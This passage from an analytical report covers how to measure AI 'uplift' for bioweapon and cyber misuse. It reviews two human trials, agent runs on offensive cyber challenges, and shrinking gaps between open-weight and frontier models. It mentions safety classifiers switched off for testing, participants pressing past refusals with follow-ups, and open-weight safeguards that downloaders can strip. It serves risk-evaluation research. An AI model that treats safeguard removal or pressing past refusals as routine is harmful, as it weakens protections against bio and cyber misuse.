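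Existing evaluations fall well short of this standard. Of the nine that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four have no reported sample size and only one has released data. Results also vary when evaluations are repeated. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift ratio of 2.1 for drafting acquisition plans, while a later card reported 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task.

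The framework's weak point is its control condition, which allows search engines and ordinary software but no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift relative to tools that are already available, which now include downloadable models. By that definition, a control group without such a model is too weak a baseline for measuring what frontier access adds.

### Two trials with people

Two large randomised trials use controls of this kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model parts of the work of producing a virus. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, in which participants attempted three multi-stage security challenges.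 The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research organisation RAND to run it.

| | Hong and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Participants | 153 novices | 157 people, novices and technical users |
| Group with AI | Internet and frontier models from three companies | Frontier models from the same three companies |
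| Control group | Internet, with language models blocked | No AI access |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without | Mostly no significant difference in completing a whole challenge |

In the biology trial, the percentages represent 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without. The ratio between them is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to a quarter. It rules out the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, but only for these novices, tasks and models.

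The trial was too small because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

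In the cyber trial, AI raised completion of the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical users. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals for these figures. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the margin of error for novices could have been as large as 22 points either way. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges with or without AI, so any effect of AI on them would have been hard to detect.

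The trials also treated safeguards differently. Hong and colleagues had the models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, switched off. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. Testing with the classifiers off comes closer to measuring what the models could add if safeguards failed, while testing with safeguards on comes closer to measuring what they add as sold. A test of consultation needs runs in which the small model consults the frontier model under each condition, with refused requests counted when safeguards are on. It also needs to account for the open-weight model's own safeguards, because anyone who has the weights can often remove them.

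Neither trial can show what a frontier model adds for someone who already has an open-weight model. That would take a third group, using an open-weight model in a good harness. The difference between this group and the frontier group would probably be smaller than the differences these trials were designed to detect, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. This is the strongest practical reason to measure what a frontier model adds in tests that involve only models.

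### From people to model runs

A test that uses only models can reuse much of the study's design, including the matched control and the main outcome chosen in advance. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Similarly, the results for the advised small model should include the trials in which it never asked for advice. When few runs finish, scoring partial progress also helps, as scoring the 22 steps did in the laboratory.

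Other features of the trials exist only because the participants were people. People remember tasks they have completed, so a trial needs separate groups, whereas a model can start afresh and attempt every task both with and without frontier access. People also differ in skill, as the gap between RAND's novices and technical users suggests, and they tire or drop out. With a model, cost is the main limit on running each set-up 320 times, although the runs still need to cover enough different tasks.

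This repetition makes the measurement of the model precise but provides little information about its user. The RAND novices gained most on the first questions of each challenge, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue. A small model doesn't need motivation, so a model-only test would miss that benefit. It would also miss the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Both groups in the biology trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A 17-point gain between model runs therefore doesn't mean that 17 more people in every hundred would succeed.

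A human trial can also understate what its participants could do with a better harness. After the cyber trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding agent. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours and used 2025 models as chatbots.

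The models were newer, the harness had changed from a chatbot to an agent, and the person no longer did the work. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models in the same agent would have separated the effect of the newer models from that of the new harness.

### A harness that upset a ranking

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) illustrates how much a missing harness-only run can matter. The consulting firm gave 18 models control of a machine in a test network, with no tool menu or other scaffolding, so these were bare runs. Each model's index averages its scores for finding software flaws and for progressing through a simulated intrusion. Claude Mythos came first with 80. The firm also reports that "Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos' performance" when paired with an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s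 own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had come 15th in the bare runs with a score of 13.

Much of the large advantage that access to Mythos gives someone who has Sonnet in the bare runs may disappear when the baseline includes the harness.

How much the harness helped Sonnet is unclear, because Booz Allen gives no score, number of runs or interval for Sonnet in the harness. Its report doesn't establish The Next Web's claim that software closed a 67-point gap. Without the harness, Sonnet scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for the intrusion, against 74 and 86 for Mythos. If the harness raised only Sonnet's intrusion score, and raised it to 86, Sonnet's index would be 43, below the 49 of the runner-up, Grok-4.5.

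Mythos had no harness in the ranking and might have gained from one too. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. Most importantly for the counterfactual, Sonnet isn't open-weight, so Anthropic can withdraw access to it. Booz Allen acknowledges it doesn't yet know what open-weight models could do in optimised harnesses.

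### A baseline that moves

Even a correct baseline soon goes out of date. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight one matches. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

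RAND's result with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which Sperisen and colleagues published on 25 June, shows why the publication date matters. If GLM-5.2 really matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, a model that anyone could download may already have been able to solve some of the same challenges by then.

The strongest open-weight model changed again within weeks. AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), dated 23 July. These are the results according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, with the US models' system-level safeguards off:

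| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Replacing GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3 as the baseline shrinks the frontier models' lead from 51.8 to 44.0 points on the first test and from 17.5 to 11.5 steps on the second. These leads compare models working alone, so they don't measure how much a small model gains from consulting a frontier model, but changing the baseline would affect that measurement too.

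Booz Allen's index has moved in the same direction. Its 28 October update expanded the index to 30 models (Booz Allen, 2026). The best Chinese score for progress through an intrusion rose from 47 to 70, while the best US score stayed at 86, so the gap fell from 39 points to 16 in under two months. The new Chinese leader, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on a user's own computer. US models kept a clear lead in finding software flaws.

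The newest open-weight model isn't always the right baseline. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier on a general measure. But its developer, Moonshot, says it reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). An older model could therefore be the stronger baseline for cyber misuse, and developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier.

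The right baseline also depends on the person's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives scores on a general capability index, taken from a Mozilla report. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 40, about 23 points below. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight high-end processors. It may be a fair baseline for a well-funded group but far too strong for someone with one machine at home.

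An uplift figure for misuse risk therefore needs to come with a date, the open-weight model and harness used to measure it, and the resources the user is assumed to have. When a stronger open-weight model appears, both the harness-only run and the advised run need to be repeated. The new model replaces the executor in the advised run, and it may need less advice than the old one or make better use of it.
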